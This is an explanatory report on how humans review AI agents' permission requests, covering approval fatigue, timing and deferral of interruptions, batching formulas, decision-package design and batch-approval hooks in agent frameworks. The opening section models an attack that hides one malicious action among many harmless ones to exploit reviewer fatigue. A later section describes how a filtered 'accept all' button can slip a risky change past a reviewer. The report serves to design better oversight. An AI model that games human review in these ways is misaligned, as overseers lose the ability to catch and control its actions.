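Anthropic's testers suggest that the most important assumption is that the engineer starts out catching every dangerous action. Suppose she instead catches 17% of them in her first 50 requests and 5% after that. If she sees all 100 actions, 8.9 of the ten dangerous ones get through. If she sees only 40, 8.5 get through. Sending fewer requests barely helps a reviewer who misses most dangerous actions even when she is fresh. Clearer requests, or a filter that blocks actions instead of referring them to her, would probably help her more.

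The model also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, if the filter refers 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time once the attacker has added 50 harmless actions. If the filter refers 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100. These results again depend on an assumed reviewer, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks designed to induce approval fatigue.

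### Does deciding wear people out?

Turan's reviewer resembles the person described by decision fatigue, an older and broader theory that making decisions is itself tiring and makes later decisions worse, whatever the work. If this were true in general, we would have good reason to expect it in people who answer agents' requests, even without a direct study of them.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over the course of a session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The sample was more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). The usual interpretation is that tired judges choose the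 easy option, which is to leave the prisoner in prison. For someone reviewing an agent's requests, the easy option is usually to approve them.

A fall from 65% to almost nothing is suspiciously large. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) uses simulations to argue that the study overestimates the effect of order. The timing of cases can produce such a pattern even if nobody tires. If favourable rulings take longer and a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases before the break will be mostly short ones, which end in refusal. Comparing early and late cases is a fair test of fatigue only if the cases are otherwise alike.

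Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to make that fair comparison in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a five-point scale. Callers reached them in a more or less random order, so the nurses couldn't save the easy cases for later.

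The first test compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with colleagues who had just started, using calls both groups took in the early afternoon. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while the second had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about four. If decision fatigue were real, the nurses who had worked longer should have chosen their own most common rating for each type of problem more often, and should have given higher ratings to be safe. The second test compared calls before and after a break.

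Andersson and colleagues found no support for either prediction. In all four analyses, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under their hypothesis of an effect. This ratio somewhat overstates the evidence against an effect, because it depends on the effect sizes the hypothesis includes, and theirs included enormous ones. The estimated effects are more informative. Tired nurses' ratings were higher by 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.10. Ratings were slightly lower just before a break than just after it, the opposite of the prediction. These results are compatible with a small effect of fatigue, but not with one close to the size of the parole result.

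In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the likely reason is that different people call at night, partly because local clinics are closed. Comparing ratings by time of day could therefore easily make a difference in callers look like fatigue in nurses.

The study covers one organisation, whose nurses had decision-support software, and it did not measure how tired they felt or whether their ratings were correct. A nurse could become less accurate without her average rating changing. The study is still a much stronger test than the parole study, and its results make decision fatigue a poor general explanation for careless approvals.

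The nurses' work also differed from an agent reviewer's in ways that point to the other explanations. A typical call lasted over six minutes and involved a person who was worried about their health. The nurses' answers varied widely: 16% of rated calls needed immediate care and 32% needed none for the time being. A nurse therefore had little chance to form a habit of giving one answer, and serious cases were not rare. Somebody who approves 50 nearly identical commands in an afternoon has ample chance to form that habit and rarely sees a serious case.

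*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends breaks, moving people between tasks and planting test cases among the real ones. Breaks may be welcome for other reasons, but the nurses' ratings give little reason to expect better decisions after one. Planted dangerous requests look more promising, because a reviewer sees danger more often and her employer can measure how much of it she catches, which her approval rate doesn't measure. If an engineer handles 200 requests a day and four are planted, she will have faced 80 tests after 20 working days. That is enough to distinguish somebody who catches 15% from somebody who catches 60%, though at 2 minutes per answer the tests take 8 minutes of her day.

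## Delaying a request until a better moment

In the invented figures used earlier, the engineer loses an expected 17 minutes if she is interrupted while typing code steadily, and 4.6 minutes if she has just opened her email. A program that holds a request until she opens her email saves her 12.4 minutes, but the agent has to wait.

The program can't know when that will be, so it has to weigh a saving that may come soon against a loss that grows every minute. It should keep holding the request as long as

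chance that she becomes free in the next minute × interruption cost saved > delay cost of that minute

Suppose the engineer opens her email every 30 minutes on average, at unpredictable times. One more minute of waiting then saves an expected 12.4 ÷ 30 = 0.41 minutes. Delaying a question about the colour of a chart loses 6 minutes per hour, or 0.1 per minute, so the program should hold it. But if every minute that a payment server is down is as bad as losing 5 minutes of her time, the program should interrupt her at once with a request to restart it.

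| Request | Expected cost if delivered at once | Expected cost if held until she opens her email |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a chart | 17 min | 4.6 + 30 × 0.1 = 7.6 min |
| Restart of the payment server | 17 min | 4.6 + 30 × 5 = 154.6 min |

### Setting a limit

The engineer may stay busy for much longer than 30 minutes. Under bounded deferral, a program holds a message while the person is busy and delivers it as soon as she is free, or when a set limit expires if she is still busy then. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, give the expected cost of a limit t as

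W(t) = g(t) × [c + f(t)] + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds

Here g(t) is the probability that she is still busy when the limit expires, c is the loss from interrupting her while she is busy, and f(t) is the loss from the delay by then. The first term covers the case in which she is still busy at the limit, when the message interrupts her after the full delay and both losses count. The integral covers the cases in which she becomes free earlier and only the delay counts. The formula counts no loss for an interruption when she is free. The engineer still loses 4.6 minutes then, so c is the additional 12.4 minutes she loses when busy, and the total for every option is 4.6 minutes higher.

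Extending the limit by a minute lowers the expected cost whenever the inequality above holds. If her chance of becoming free and the delay cost per minute both stay constant, the inequality either always holds, and the program should wait until she is free, or never holds, and it should deliver the request at once. If only her chance stays constant, a limit between these two extremes is best only when the delay cost per minute starts low and later becomes high.

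The loss from delay often follows this pattern for a non-blocking request. Suppose the sales-report agent has 40 minutes of other work before it needs to know the time zone. Waiting loses no time until then. After that, each minute of waiting loses a full minute, which is more than the 0.41 minutes it saves, so the limit should be 40 minutes. There is a 74% chance that the engineer opens her email before then. The expected loss is 0.74 × 4.6 + 0.26 × 17, or about 7.9 minutes, compared with 12.5 without a limit and 17 for asking at once.

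The loss from delay can also level off again, for instance once the meeting the report was for is over. Achlioptas and Horvitz therefore compare the loss from delivering at the limit with the loss from waiting indefinitely before choosing between them.

### How long people stay busy

Deferral helps little if people rarely become free before the time limit. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studied 113 Microsoft employees who had written rules for when software should count them as busy. The rules used their computer activity and whether the software detected a conversation nearby. Over three working days, the employees had 4,803 busy periods, which lasted 43 seconds on average (standard deviation 52 seconds). The great majority ended within one or two minutes.

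Horvitz and colleagues call these durations an upper bound on how long a message would wait, since it can arrive partway through a busy period. But the average duration is not an upper bound on the average wait, because a message is more likely to arrive during a long busy period than a short one. Based on the mean and standard deviation they report, a message that arrives at a random moment of busy time would wait about 53 seconds on average, which is still a short delay for most requests.

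The researchers also used a week of real email from two employees to calculate how delaying alerts, with a limit on the delay, would have affected interruptions. With a limit of 4 minutes, alerts during busy periods would have fallen from 20 to 4 for a program manager and from 80 to none for a lead developer. An automatic classifier had sorted the emails into three urgency classes, and each class could have its own limit. For the developer, limits of a little over 1 minute for high urgency, 3 minutes for medium and 4 minutes for low would have been enough to prevent every alert during a busy period.

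The same classes would suit agents' requests. The request about the payment server would be high urgency with no wait, the time-zone question medium urgency with a maximum wait of 40 minutes, and the chart colour question low urgency with a maximum wait of several hours.

These are calculations from logs, and nobody in the email study received a delayed alert, so they don't show that people felt less disturbed. Average busy periods of 43 seconds also seem short for concentrated work. In another study, a program manager and a software developer watched video of themselves and marked when an interruption would have been most disruptive. The marked periods averaged 21 seconds for the program manager and 202 seconds for the developer. If the engineer leaves her code for ten seconds to look up a function, a simple rule may count her as free while she is still working on a problem. A better detector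 would identify when she has finished a task.

### Breakpoints

A breakpoint is the boundary between two units of a person's work. Iqbal and Bailey (2010) distinguish three sizes in *Oasis*. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint when she stops editing code and starts to compile and debug it, a medium one when she moves to another source file in the same project, and a coarse one when she leaves the project for something unrelated, such as a media player. They found that observers who watched recordings of people's computer work mostly agreed with those people about where the breakpoints were.

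In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed 25 people recordings of three computer tasks and asked them to mark the boundaries between steps. Adamczyk and Bailey then predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be boundaries that many people had marked, and the worst would be in the middle of a step.

Sixteen students then corrected a document, summarised short news films and searched for academic publications. In some trials, a news story filled the screen and the student had to choose a headline for it straight away. An experimenter watching the student's screen triggered the story at a predicted best moment, at a predicted worst moment or at random. In the editing task, for example, the predicted best moment was just after the student finished a correction, and the predicted worst was while the student was making one.

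Students were 56% less annoyed when interrupted at the best moments than at the worst, and 43% less than at random ones. The comparison with random moments is more relevant to agents, which currently mostly ask without regard to what the person is doing. Timing also affected frustration, time pressure and mental effort, but had no reliable effect on how mentally demanding students found the task or how well they thought they had done. Sixteen students are too few to estimate the size of the benefit precisely, though they did three quite different tasks.

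Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions between tasks with interruptions during them, using short exercises such as adding, counting and reading. According to Iqbal and Bailey, people interrupted during a task took up to 27% longer to complete it, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as anxious. In their own earlier experiments, Iqbal and Bailey found that people resumed work faster and felt less frustrated when notifications arrived at breakpoints, and that coarser breakpoints helped more. They think this is because mental effort drops briefly at breakpoints.

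Oasis is a system that finds breakpoints automatically. An application with something to deliver can have Oasis hold it until the next fine, medium or coarse breakpoint. Oasis runs statistical models on the user's actions to detect that breakpoint, then signals the application. It can detect coarse breakpoints from operating system events, but it needs a plug-in for each program to detect fine and medium ones.

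The choice of breakpoint size also trades off interruption against delay. The engineer may reach a fine breakpoint, such as compiling her code, every few minutes, but a coarse one, such as leaving the project, only twice a day. An agent with a blocking question could wait for a fine breakpoint, and an agent with a question about a chart could wait for a coarse one. Both could have a time limit in case the breakpoint never comes.

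### Who chooses the moment

A program doesn't have to guess when the engineer is free if she can choose the moment herself. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested this alternative in a computer game. The 36 players moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building, and had to bounce each jumper three times. Every 3.4 seconds on average, another task came up that required them to match a figure by shape or colour. This matching task covered the game, which kept running.

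The immediate method showed each matching task as soon as it arose. The negotiated method flashed the screen for 150 milliseconds and let the player decide when to open the task. With the mediated method, a program counted the jumpers in the air and held the tasks until there were few jumpers or too many tasks were waiting. With four or more jumpers in the air, for example, it interrupted the player only when more than six tasks were waiting. The scheduled method showed the tasks every 25 seconds, which resembles giving an engineer fixed review times.

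| Method | What it served well | What it served badly |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Prompt and complete handling of the matching tasks | Efficiency in the game, accuracy and speed in the matching tasks, avoiding wrong key presses |
| Negotiated | Accuracy and efficiency in the game | Prompt and complete handling of the matching tasks |
| Mediated | Efficiency in the game, complete handling of the matching tasks | Predictability |
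| Scheduled | Few switches, predictability | Accuracy and efficiency in the game, prompt and complete handling of the matching tasks |

McFarlane recommends the negotiated method unless small differences in promptness are critical, in which case the immediate method is better. For an engineer, that would mean a quiet notice on her screen for most requests and an alarm for those about the payment server.

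Players made more wrong matches with the immediate method than with any other, but they also attempted more matches. As a share of attempts, only the difference from the scheduled method was statistically reliable. This is weak evidence that people answer an agent's question slightly worse when it interrupts them in the middle of something.

The scheduled method probably did so badly in the game because it could interrupt players while several people were in the air, and players then had to finish about seven accumulated matching tasks before returning to the game. An engineer can usually leave her code for ten minutes without harm. She also gets four requests an hour, whereas McFarlane's players got about 18 a minute, which left the mediating program little time to wait for a lull. His results are therefore a poor guide to how scheduled and mediated delivery would compare for her.

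Players also disagreed about which method was best. Seventeen of the 36 preferred the negotiated method, seven the mediated, six the immediate and five the scheduled, and one gave no valid ranking. Players tended to do best with the method they preferred, so McFarlane suggests letting people choose. But they ranked the methods after playing, and may have preferred the one that had gone well.

### Coding assistants that choose their moment

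The closest recent evidence comes from coding assistants that offer suggestions without being asked. *Need Help?* (2024) describes one that makes a suggestion after the programmer has been idle for 5 seconds, but waits at least 20 seconds after the last suggestion or other interaction. It drops the suggestion if the programmer starts typing before it appears, and responds immediately when the code produces an error. The two time limits are estimates from a pilot with four people. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a deployed system that adjusts the delay within fixed bounds, based on how the developer reacted to earlier suggestions.

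*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that offers advice on code quality at three moments during developers' ordinary work. The researchers built it into an editor made by JetBrains, a software company that employs two of them. Fifteen professional developers used the assistant for five days.

| When the assistant offered advice | Offers | Developer opened it | Developer dismissed it |
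|---|---|---|---|
| After she saved a finished set of changes to the project's history (a commit) | 155 | 52% | – |
| After she gave the assistant an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After she rejected an edit by the assistant | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The higher figure after commits fits the research on breakpoints, since a commit usually marks the end of a unit of work. But the offers differed in content as well as timing. The assistant offered to review the work after a commit, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more help to someone who had just turned some down. One developer said this felt "like advertisement". Isolating the effect of timing would require offering the same review at randomly chosen moments. The sample was also small, and the number of computers in use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth.

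Developers took 45.4 seconds on average to act on code the assistant offered unprompted and 101.4 seconds to act on code they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues describe the unprompted suggestions as well timed, but they didn't compare them with badly timed ones. The unprompted suggestions also more often included a patch that developers could apply directly, which by itself could explain much of the difference.

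A developer who ignores a suggestion about code quality loses at most some useful advice, but if she dismisses a blocking request, the agent stays idle until somebody answers. An assistant can therefore wait indefinitely for a good moment to make a suggestion or drop it, as the one in *Need Help?* does, while a program that holds blocking requests can only postpone them. The share of offers that people open is a reasonable measure of success for suggestions. For blocking requests, it would be more useful to measure how long the agent waited and whether the answer was right. A commit is also a good time to discuss the code in it, but may be no better than other breakpoints for a question about someone else's sales report.

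In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose a design for agents that do background tasks while a person works on something else. They distinguish unsolicited suggestions from clarifications and requests for a decision, which place different demands on attention. In their prototype, each task has a small label at the edge of the screen that turns partly transparent after three seconds if nothing needs attention. When the agent lacks information, a question appears at the edge without moving the cursor out of the user's document. The question stays until she reads or dismisses it. It and her reply remain attached to the task, so she doesn't have to search an old conversation for context.

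This is McFarlane's negotiated method with a sign that stays visible, and people might leave its requests unanswered, as he found with his method. Jin and colleagues therefore argue that a request should be more prominent if a delay would be harmful. They have not tested the design with users, and a late answer would do little harm in any of their examples, which are playing music, showing clocks, checking a project's popularity and comparing share prices.

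### How deferral fails

The agent may assign the wrong urgency to its request. If it marks the restart of the payment server as something that can wait, the expected loss rises from 17 minutes to about 155. Treating the chart question as urgent wastes 9.4 minutes. On these figures, the program should interrupt the engineer whenever there is more than about a 6% chance that a request is as urgent as the server. But if an agent marks everything as urgent, none of its requests are deferred, and an agent with information about only its own task has little basis for comparing its request with others. It would be safer to set the urgency class from facts a program can check, such as whether the agent has stopped or whether a live system is down.

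Software can also misread whether she is busy. Five seconds without typing may mean that she is between tasks or that she is thinking hard about a bug. If the software mistakes a video for a conversation, it may count her as busy all afternoon. Every request then waits for its full limit, even if she has taken several breaks, and may reach her just as she has started to concentrate again, which is worse for her than no deferral. If she has gone home, she is no longer busy but can't answer either, so the system needs a fallback.

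Circumstances can change while a request waits. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a folder of temporary files, and a second agent saves a report there before the request is delivered. The engineer then approves a deletion that is no longer safe. The agent should check the folder again just before the request appears and once more before it acts. Jin and colleagues add that if an action is no longer available, the interface should show this instead of giving the same button a new meaning. Waiting can also help, because an agent that finds the answer in the meantime can withdraw its question before the engineer sees it.

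Finally, held requests can pile up, and Achlioptas and Horvitz's formula doesn't account for this because it applies to each message separately. For example, the engineer might concentrate for two hours while a request arrives every 15 minutes from the start, and each can be held for at most 40 minutes. Six of the eight requests reach their limit before she finishes, so she is interrupted six times, each time by a request that has waited 40 minutes. If the program instead delivers all held requests whenever one reaches its limit, she is interrupted only twice, after 40 and 85 minutes, with three requests each time.

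## Grouping decisions into packages

In the last example, delivering all the held requests at once meant the engineer had to stop twice instead of six times. That saving doesn't depend on what the requests are about. If they are related, answering them also takes less effort, because she has to recall the background only once.

### Which requests to group

The fourteen questions about broken links belong in one package because they share a context. Requests that call for the same kind of choice also go well together, even if they come from different agents. If three agents each ask whether to upgrade a software library, the engineer can decide to allow no major changes before Friday's release and apply that rule to all three requests.

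Questions in the same package should also have similar deadlines. The questions about the sales report's time zone and chart colours share a context, but if the agent holds both until the colour decision is due in the afternoon, it may sit idle all morning because it doesn't know the time zone.

So should risk. A person who has just approved ten routine upgrades may approve a dangerous one in the same rhythm.

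When the grouping criteria are strict, fewer requests qualify for each package, so each request waits longer for others that can be grouped with it. How long requests should wait depends on whether a package is sent at a fixed time, when it is full, or when the first urgent request arrives.

### The best interval between sessions

Suppose the engineer answers requests every T hours. Each session costs her S minutes of concentration, or S/T per hour. Requests arrive at a steady rate of r per hour, so each waits T/2 hours on average. If an hour of waiting is as bad as losing d minutes of her time, then

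hourly cost = S/T + r × d × T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −S/T² + r × d/2, to zero gives

best interval T = √(2S / (r × d))

lowest hourly cost = √(2 × S × r × d)

This is the standard inventory-management formula for how much stock to order at a time, applied to requests. The engineer's fixed overhead for each session corresponds to a shop's fixed cost per delivery, and the harm from delaying each queued request corresponds to the cost of storing each item on the shelf.

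In the running example, S is 10, r is 4 and d is 6. The best interval is √(20/24) = 0.91 hours, or about 55 minutes, and the cost is about 22 minutes an hour. Interrupting her for each request costs r × S = 40. (The answers themselves take 8 minutes an hour on any schedule, so both figures leave them out.)

Fixed sessions are better than immediate requests only if √(2 × S × r × d) is less than r × S, which means d must be below r × S/2, or 20 in this example. When d is exactly 20, the best interval is half an hour and the average package contains two requests.

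Nobody can measure d precisely, but even a large error in it does fairly little harm. If the engineer overestimates d by a factor of four, she holds sessions twice as often as she should, and her loss rises by only 25%, to about 27 minutes an hour.

### Full packages and urgent requests

The program could instead deliver a package as soon as it contains N requests. The newest request then doesn't wait at all and the oldest waits for N − 1 others to arrive, so

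hourly cost = r × S/N + d × (N − 1)/2

| Requests per package | Cost of sessions per hour | Cost of waiting per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 min | 0 min | 40 min |
| 2 | 20 min | 3 min | 23 min |
| 3 | 13.3 min | 6 min | 19.3 min |
| 4 | 10 min | 9 min | 19 min |
| 5 | 8 min | 12 min | 20 min |
| 8 | 5 min | 21 min | 26 min |

Packages of four lose about 3 fewer minutes an hour than the best fixed schedule. Grouping is still worthwhile when delays do more harm, since even packages of two beat immediate requests whenever d is below r × S, which is 40.

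However, this trigger needs a time limit, because if requests become rare in the evening, three may wait all night for a fourth. The trigger also interrupts the engineer at times she can't predict. If she loses only 7 minutes to a session she expects, perhaps because she plans it for just after lunch, fixed sessions take 18.3 minutes an hour and become slightly better again.

A request to restart the payment server can't wait for either trigger. Since it will interrupt her anyway, the program can deliver the waiting requests below it and restart the timer. Suppose the server fails 30 minutes into a 55-minute interval, with two other requests waiting. Each of them waits 25 minutes less, and she avoids a second interruption 25 minutes later. A practical scheduler would probably treat an urgent request as a third trigger and deliver whenever any of the three occurs.

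### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that delay causes the same loss per hour for every request, starting immediately. That is wrong for the time-zone question, where delay causes no loss while the agent has other work and a large loss once that work runs out.

The formula also assumes that waiting doesn't affect when new requests arrive, but a blocked agent can't ask its next question until it has an answer to the last one. Suppose an agent needs six answers in turn and works for five minutes between them. With immediate answers, it finishes in well under an hour. With a session every 55 minutes, the task takes more than four and a half hours, because the agent asks each new question soon after a session has ended and waits almost the whole interval for the next one. The formula predicts an average wait of only half the interval.

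Finally, the formula does not account for the quality of the answers. It assumes that each one takes 2 minutes, whether the engineer sees the request alone or with nine others. Related requests may be quicker to answer together, but grouping or ordering them may also change what she decides.

### Experiments with batched messages

The engineer might also worry about what is in the queue and keep checking it, which would defeat the purpose of fixed sessions. Researchers have tested how people respond to such schedules, though with email and phone notifications instead of agents' requests.

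In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, Kushlev and Dunn (2015) studied 124 adults, about two-thirds of them students, for two working weeks. They asked participants to spend one week checking their email three times a day, with the inbox closed in between, and the other week checking as often as they could, with alerts on. The order of the two weeks was random.

People reported checking their email 4.7 times a day in the limited week and 12.5 times in the other, although they received about the same number of emails. On a scale from 0 to 4, their daily stress was 1.46 in the limited week and 1.55 in the other. They also felt less distracted by email, but they rated the week as a whole as equally stressful and felt no more productive. Kushlev and Dunn measured many outcomes and warn that the effect on stress may be due to chance. They also recruited people who sometimes felt overwhelmed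 by email and could choose when to read it, and such people should benefit more than most.

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) compared different intervals in a larger experiment. For two weeks, an app controlled the notifications of 237 smartphone owners in India, who were randomly assigned to receive them as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or never. Everyone could still open an app to look for messages. All but the last row of the table are ratings from 1 to 7, and an asterisk marks a statistically reliable difference from the usual delivery.

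| | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39* | 2.32* | 2.07* |
| Stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42* | 2.94 |
| Productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94* | 4.50 |
| Anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17* |
| Missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62* | 3.47* |
| Phone unlocks | 57.3 | 50.0 | 37.2* | 46.0 |

Delivering notifications three times a day lowered stress and made people feel more productive. Receiving no notifications had neither benefit and made people more anxious. Hourly delivery, which is close to the engineer's best interval of 55 minutes, made people feel less interrupted but had no other reliable effect. Average stress and productivity with hourly delivery fell between the levels for usual delivery and three times a day, so a small benefit is possible. An hourly schedule should save the engineer some interruptions,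 but she may not feel much calmer.

The fifth row shows a drawback of batching. People who received notifications three times a day felt they were missing important ones about as much as people who received none. The app held back all notifications alike, so an urgent message could wait six hours. A scheduler that delivers urgent requests at once might avoid this worry, provided the engineer trusts it to recognise them.

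These results are less certain than they may appear in the table. Fitz and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they excluded the 31% of participants who completed too few surveys. Participants also reported only how productive they felt, and nobody measured their work.

The closest attempt to replicate Kushlev and Dunn's study in a workplace, *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022), found weaker effects. A Dutch financial company asked four teams to check email at most three times a day for a month, while three other teams carried on as usual. The company chose the teams by location, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and only 53 of the 112 employees completed the final survey.

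The teams that batched their email rated interruptions at 2.90 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.38 in the other teams, a difference that could be due to chance. The batching teams were less emotionally exhausted just after the month ended, but the evidence for this was weak once Wijngaards and colleagues accounted for how exhausted people had been beforehand, and it had disappeared after two more weeks. The benefit was greater for people who received at least 25 emails a day and for those who didn't think the company expected quick replies.

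Many participants didn't keep to the schedule. When asked why, 72% mentioned matters involving clients. They evidently judged that making a client wait would be worse than being interrupted. Under the formula, interruption is also the better choice when d is high.

In a randomised trial with 205 people, *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) found that turning off phone notifications for a week had no effect on how often people checked their phones or on how productive or distracted they felt, but made them worry more about missing something. Fitz and colleagues found similar results for people who received no notifications. These findings are an argument against an engineer simply muting her agents and planning to check on them now and then.

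None of these experiments measured what senders lost by waiting or whether people gave worse answers. They support only the part of the formula about interruptions, and the effects they found there are modest.

### What a good package contains

The engineer's wait is wasted if she can't understand the package when she opens it. *The Decision Packet*, the practitioner's account that the broken-links example came from, gives the most detailed description of package design. Its author built an open-source tool that turns an agent's questions into a web page with one row for each decision. His experience is a single case, and he did not compare the tool with other methods.

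Each row names the item in language the reviewer understands, gives the agent's recommendation and reasons, and links to evidence. It also explains what will happen if she accepts the recommendation and if she doesn't. The options describe actual outcomes, such as keeping an emergency switch with a named owner, keeping it and scheduling a drill, or removing it. A yes-or-no choice wouldn't distinguish between the first two. The reviewer can also add a note with a condition, such as "not until the payments freeze lifts".

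The page marks the recommended option but doesn't preselect it. If it did, someone could copy the result back to the agent without deciding anything, and it would look like a full set of decisions. Rows that the reviewer skips are recorded as undecided, so the agent can't mistake them for approvals.

A reviewer can accept all remaining recommendations with one button. The tool asks her to confirm and records that she accepted those rows in bulk. If something goes wrong later, her colleagues can see whether she accepted a recommendation in bulk or individually, but not how carefully she considered it. She may have studied every row before pressing the button, or clicked through them one at a time without reading.

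The tool also ties each answer to the exact text of the package. It computes a digest, a short code that changes whenever the text changes, and rejects an answer given to a different version. If the engineer approves an upgrade of the reports service and the agent then changes the target to the payments service, her approval no longer counts. The digest doesn't cover web pages that a row links to, so that evidence can still change after she has read it.

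The first version of one package had fifteen rows about a research project, with working buttons and marked recommendations, but the project's author decided none of them. The rows were full of internal test codes and jargon that only the agent session that wrote them could explain. The rewritten version stated who the reader was, explained unfamiliar terms and described what each choice would change, and he decided all fifteen in one pass. He had seen the material before by then, which may have helped. Still, he couldn't follow his own agent's first set of questions about his own project, so a colleague would have been even less likely to understand them.

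Preparing such a page also takes work, which the interval formula doesn't include. The tool normally has a minimum of five rows, and its author suggests that an ordinary conversation may be enough for three simple questions.

### Approving a plan in advance

In plan approval, an agent asks permission for several steps at once, before it reaches them. For example, the agent that moves customer records to a new database does so in nine steps. If it interrupted the engineer separately for each step, she would spend 10 minutes on each interruption and 2 on each decision, or 9 × (10 + 2) = 108 minutes in total. Reviewing the plan takes her 10 + (9 × 2) = 28 minutes, and the agent doesn't have to stop between steps.

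Grouping decisions could prevent many interruptions because agents ask so often. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined ask for permission during the work, and they note that one coding task can trigger dozens of requests. But they argue that nobody can specify every permission in advance, because new goals emerge and the agent has to revise its plan along the way.

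If each of the nine steps has a 10% chance of turning out differently enough to need a new decision, the whole plan goes through unchanged only about four times in ten. Even so, the agent asks an average of only 0.9 further questions, so the total is about 39 minutes instead of 108.

Approving a plan as a package is safe only if the agent asks again when the plan changes. An approval should therefore include limits that a program can check, such as which database the agent may write to and how many records it may delete. Claude Code users reject a far larger share of plans than of permission requests, which suggests that people engage with plans, though the difference may be partly a matter of taste.

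### Batch approval in agent software

Several permission requests can also arise at once, because a language model may call several tools in one turn, for example to delete three files and read a fourth. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lets developers add hooks, which are pieces of code that run at set points in the agent's loop. One hook pauses a single tool call, and another pauses the whole batch before any call runs.

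This kind of grouping doesn't wait for a package to fill, but it can still delay harmless work. According to Strands Agents' *Interrupts*, if a hook pauses a single call, other calls running at the same time continue. If the hook pauses the whole batch, the agent can't read the fourth file until someone has decided about the other three.

A sample hook in the Strands Agents documentation prompts the reviewer to approve or reject several dangerous tool calls with one yes or no. The prompt shows only the number of calls, not which files the agent wants to delete. The sample for single calls does show the files, and developers can add those details to the batch prompt.

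LangChain's agent framework also pauses once per turn by default. The reviewer must decide on each action separately, and she can approve, edit or reject it, or reply to the agent directly. Her decisions go back as a list, which LangChain says must follow the order of the actions. If the program that collects her answers reorders them, her approval could be applied to the wrong action. An alternative mode avoids this by raising a separate request for each action and matching each answer to an identifier.

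A package can also omit an action that needs approval. Ortus Solutions, a software company, describes this fault in earlier versions of its agent software. In its example, a model requested a weather lookup and an email in the same turn. The software stopped at the first action and asked for approval. Once the reviewer approved the weather lookup, the agent finished its run without showing her the email. The corrected version presents both actions together.

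### Keeping dangerous requests apart

Even a complete package can hide a dangerous request among routine ones. *The Decision Packet* describes how this can happen in its author's own tool, where a filter shows only routine rows but the button for accepting all remaining recommendations ignores the filter. In a demonstration with three rows, a reviewer who selects the filter sees one routine upgrade. If she then presses the button and confirms, she accepts all three recommendations, including an upgrade to the payments service during a freeze. The button does state that three items remain, so an attentive reviewer could notice the problem. The author recommends deciding the exceptions first or putting the routine items in a separate package.

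Requiring a single answer for the whole package also tempts people to approve items they would reject individually. Suppose an agent asks an engineer for permission to delete twelve folders, one of which holds the only copy of a customer's data. She can protect the data by refusing, but she then blocks eleven useful deletions and has to explain what was wrong. The more routine items there are, the more she loses by refusing and the more tempted she is to approve. A package should let her reject one item and accept the rest.

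Separate packages for routine and risky requests would help a reviewer divide her time. If she has 10 minutes for twenty requests, two of them risky, an even split gives each request 30 seconds. If she spends only 10 seconds on each routine request, she has three and a half minutes for each risky one. She may not use the time that way, since Yan's participants did not block more of the excessive actions when the system had already removed many of the harmless ones.

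The engineer should normally review both packages in the same session. If half of her requests were risky and she reviewed each group on its own schedule, her minimum would be 31 minutes an hour instead of 22, because she would have two sets of interruptions.

This depends on sorting the requests correctly, since a dangerous request in the routine package gets less attention than it would in a mixed one. *The Decision Packet* gives a made-up but plausible example in which an agent looks for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) that seem to be no longer needed. One of them can shut down payments in an emergency. It is normally off and hasn't changed for a long time, so a program that sorts flags by age would put it with the routine removals. It would be safer for the sorting program to check what each flag controls and treat a flag as risky whenever it can't tell.

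## How packages and order affect judgement

Whoever arranges the engineer's queue also decides which requests she sees next to each other, and this could change what she approves even when the requests stay the same.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of people judging other people's cases, such as interviewers, asylum judges and doctors who read X-rays. Two experiments described earlier, Anthropic's with planted dangerous commands and Yan's with a simulated assistant, used agents' requests. But neither compared how people judged the same request alone and in a package, so the predictions for agents below are inferred from other kinds of work.

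### Comparing requests side by side

Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve spending $40 on a test run. If she sees only this request, she may not know whether $40 is a lot. If the same package includes requests for three similar runs at $5 each, she will probably ask why this one costs eight times as much.

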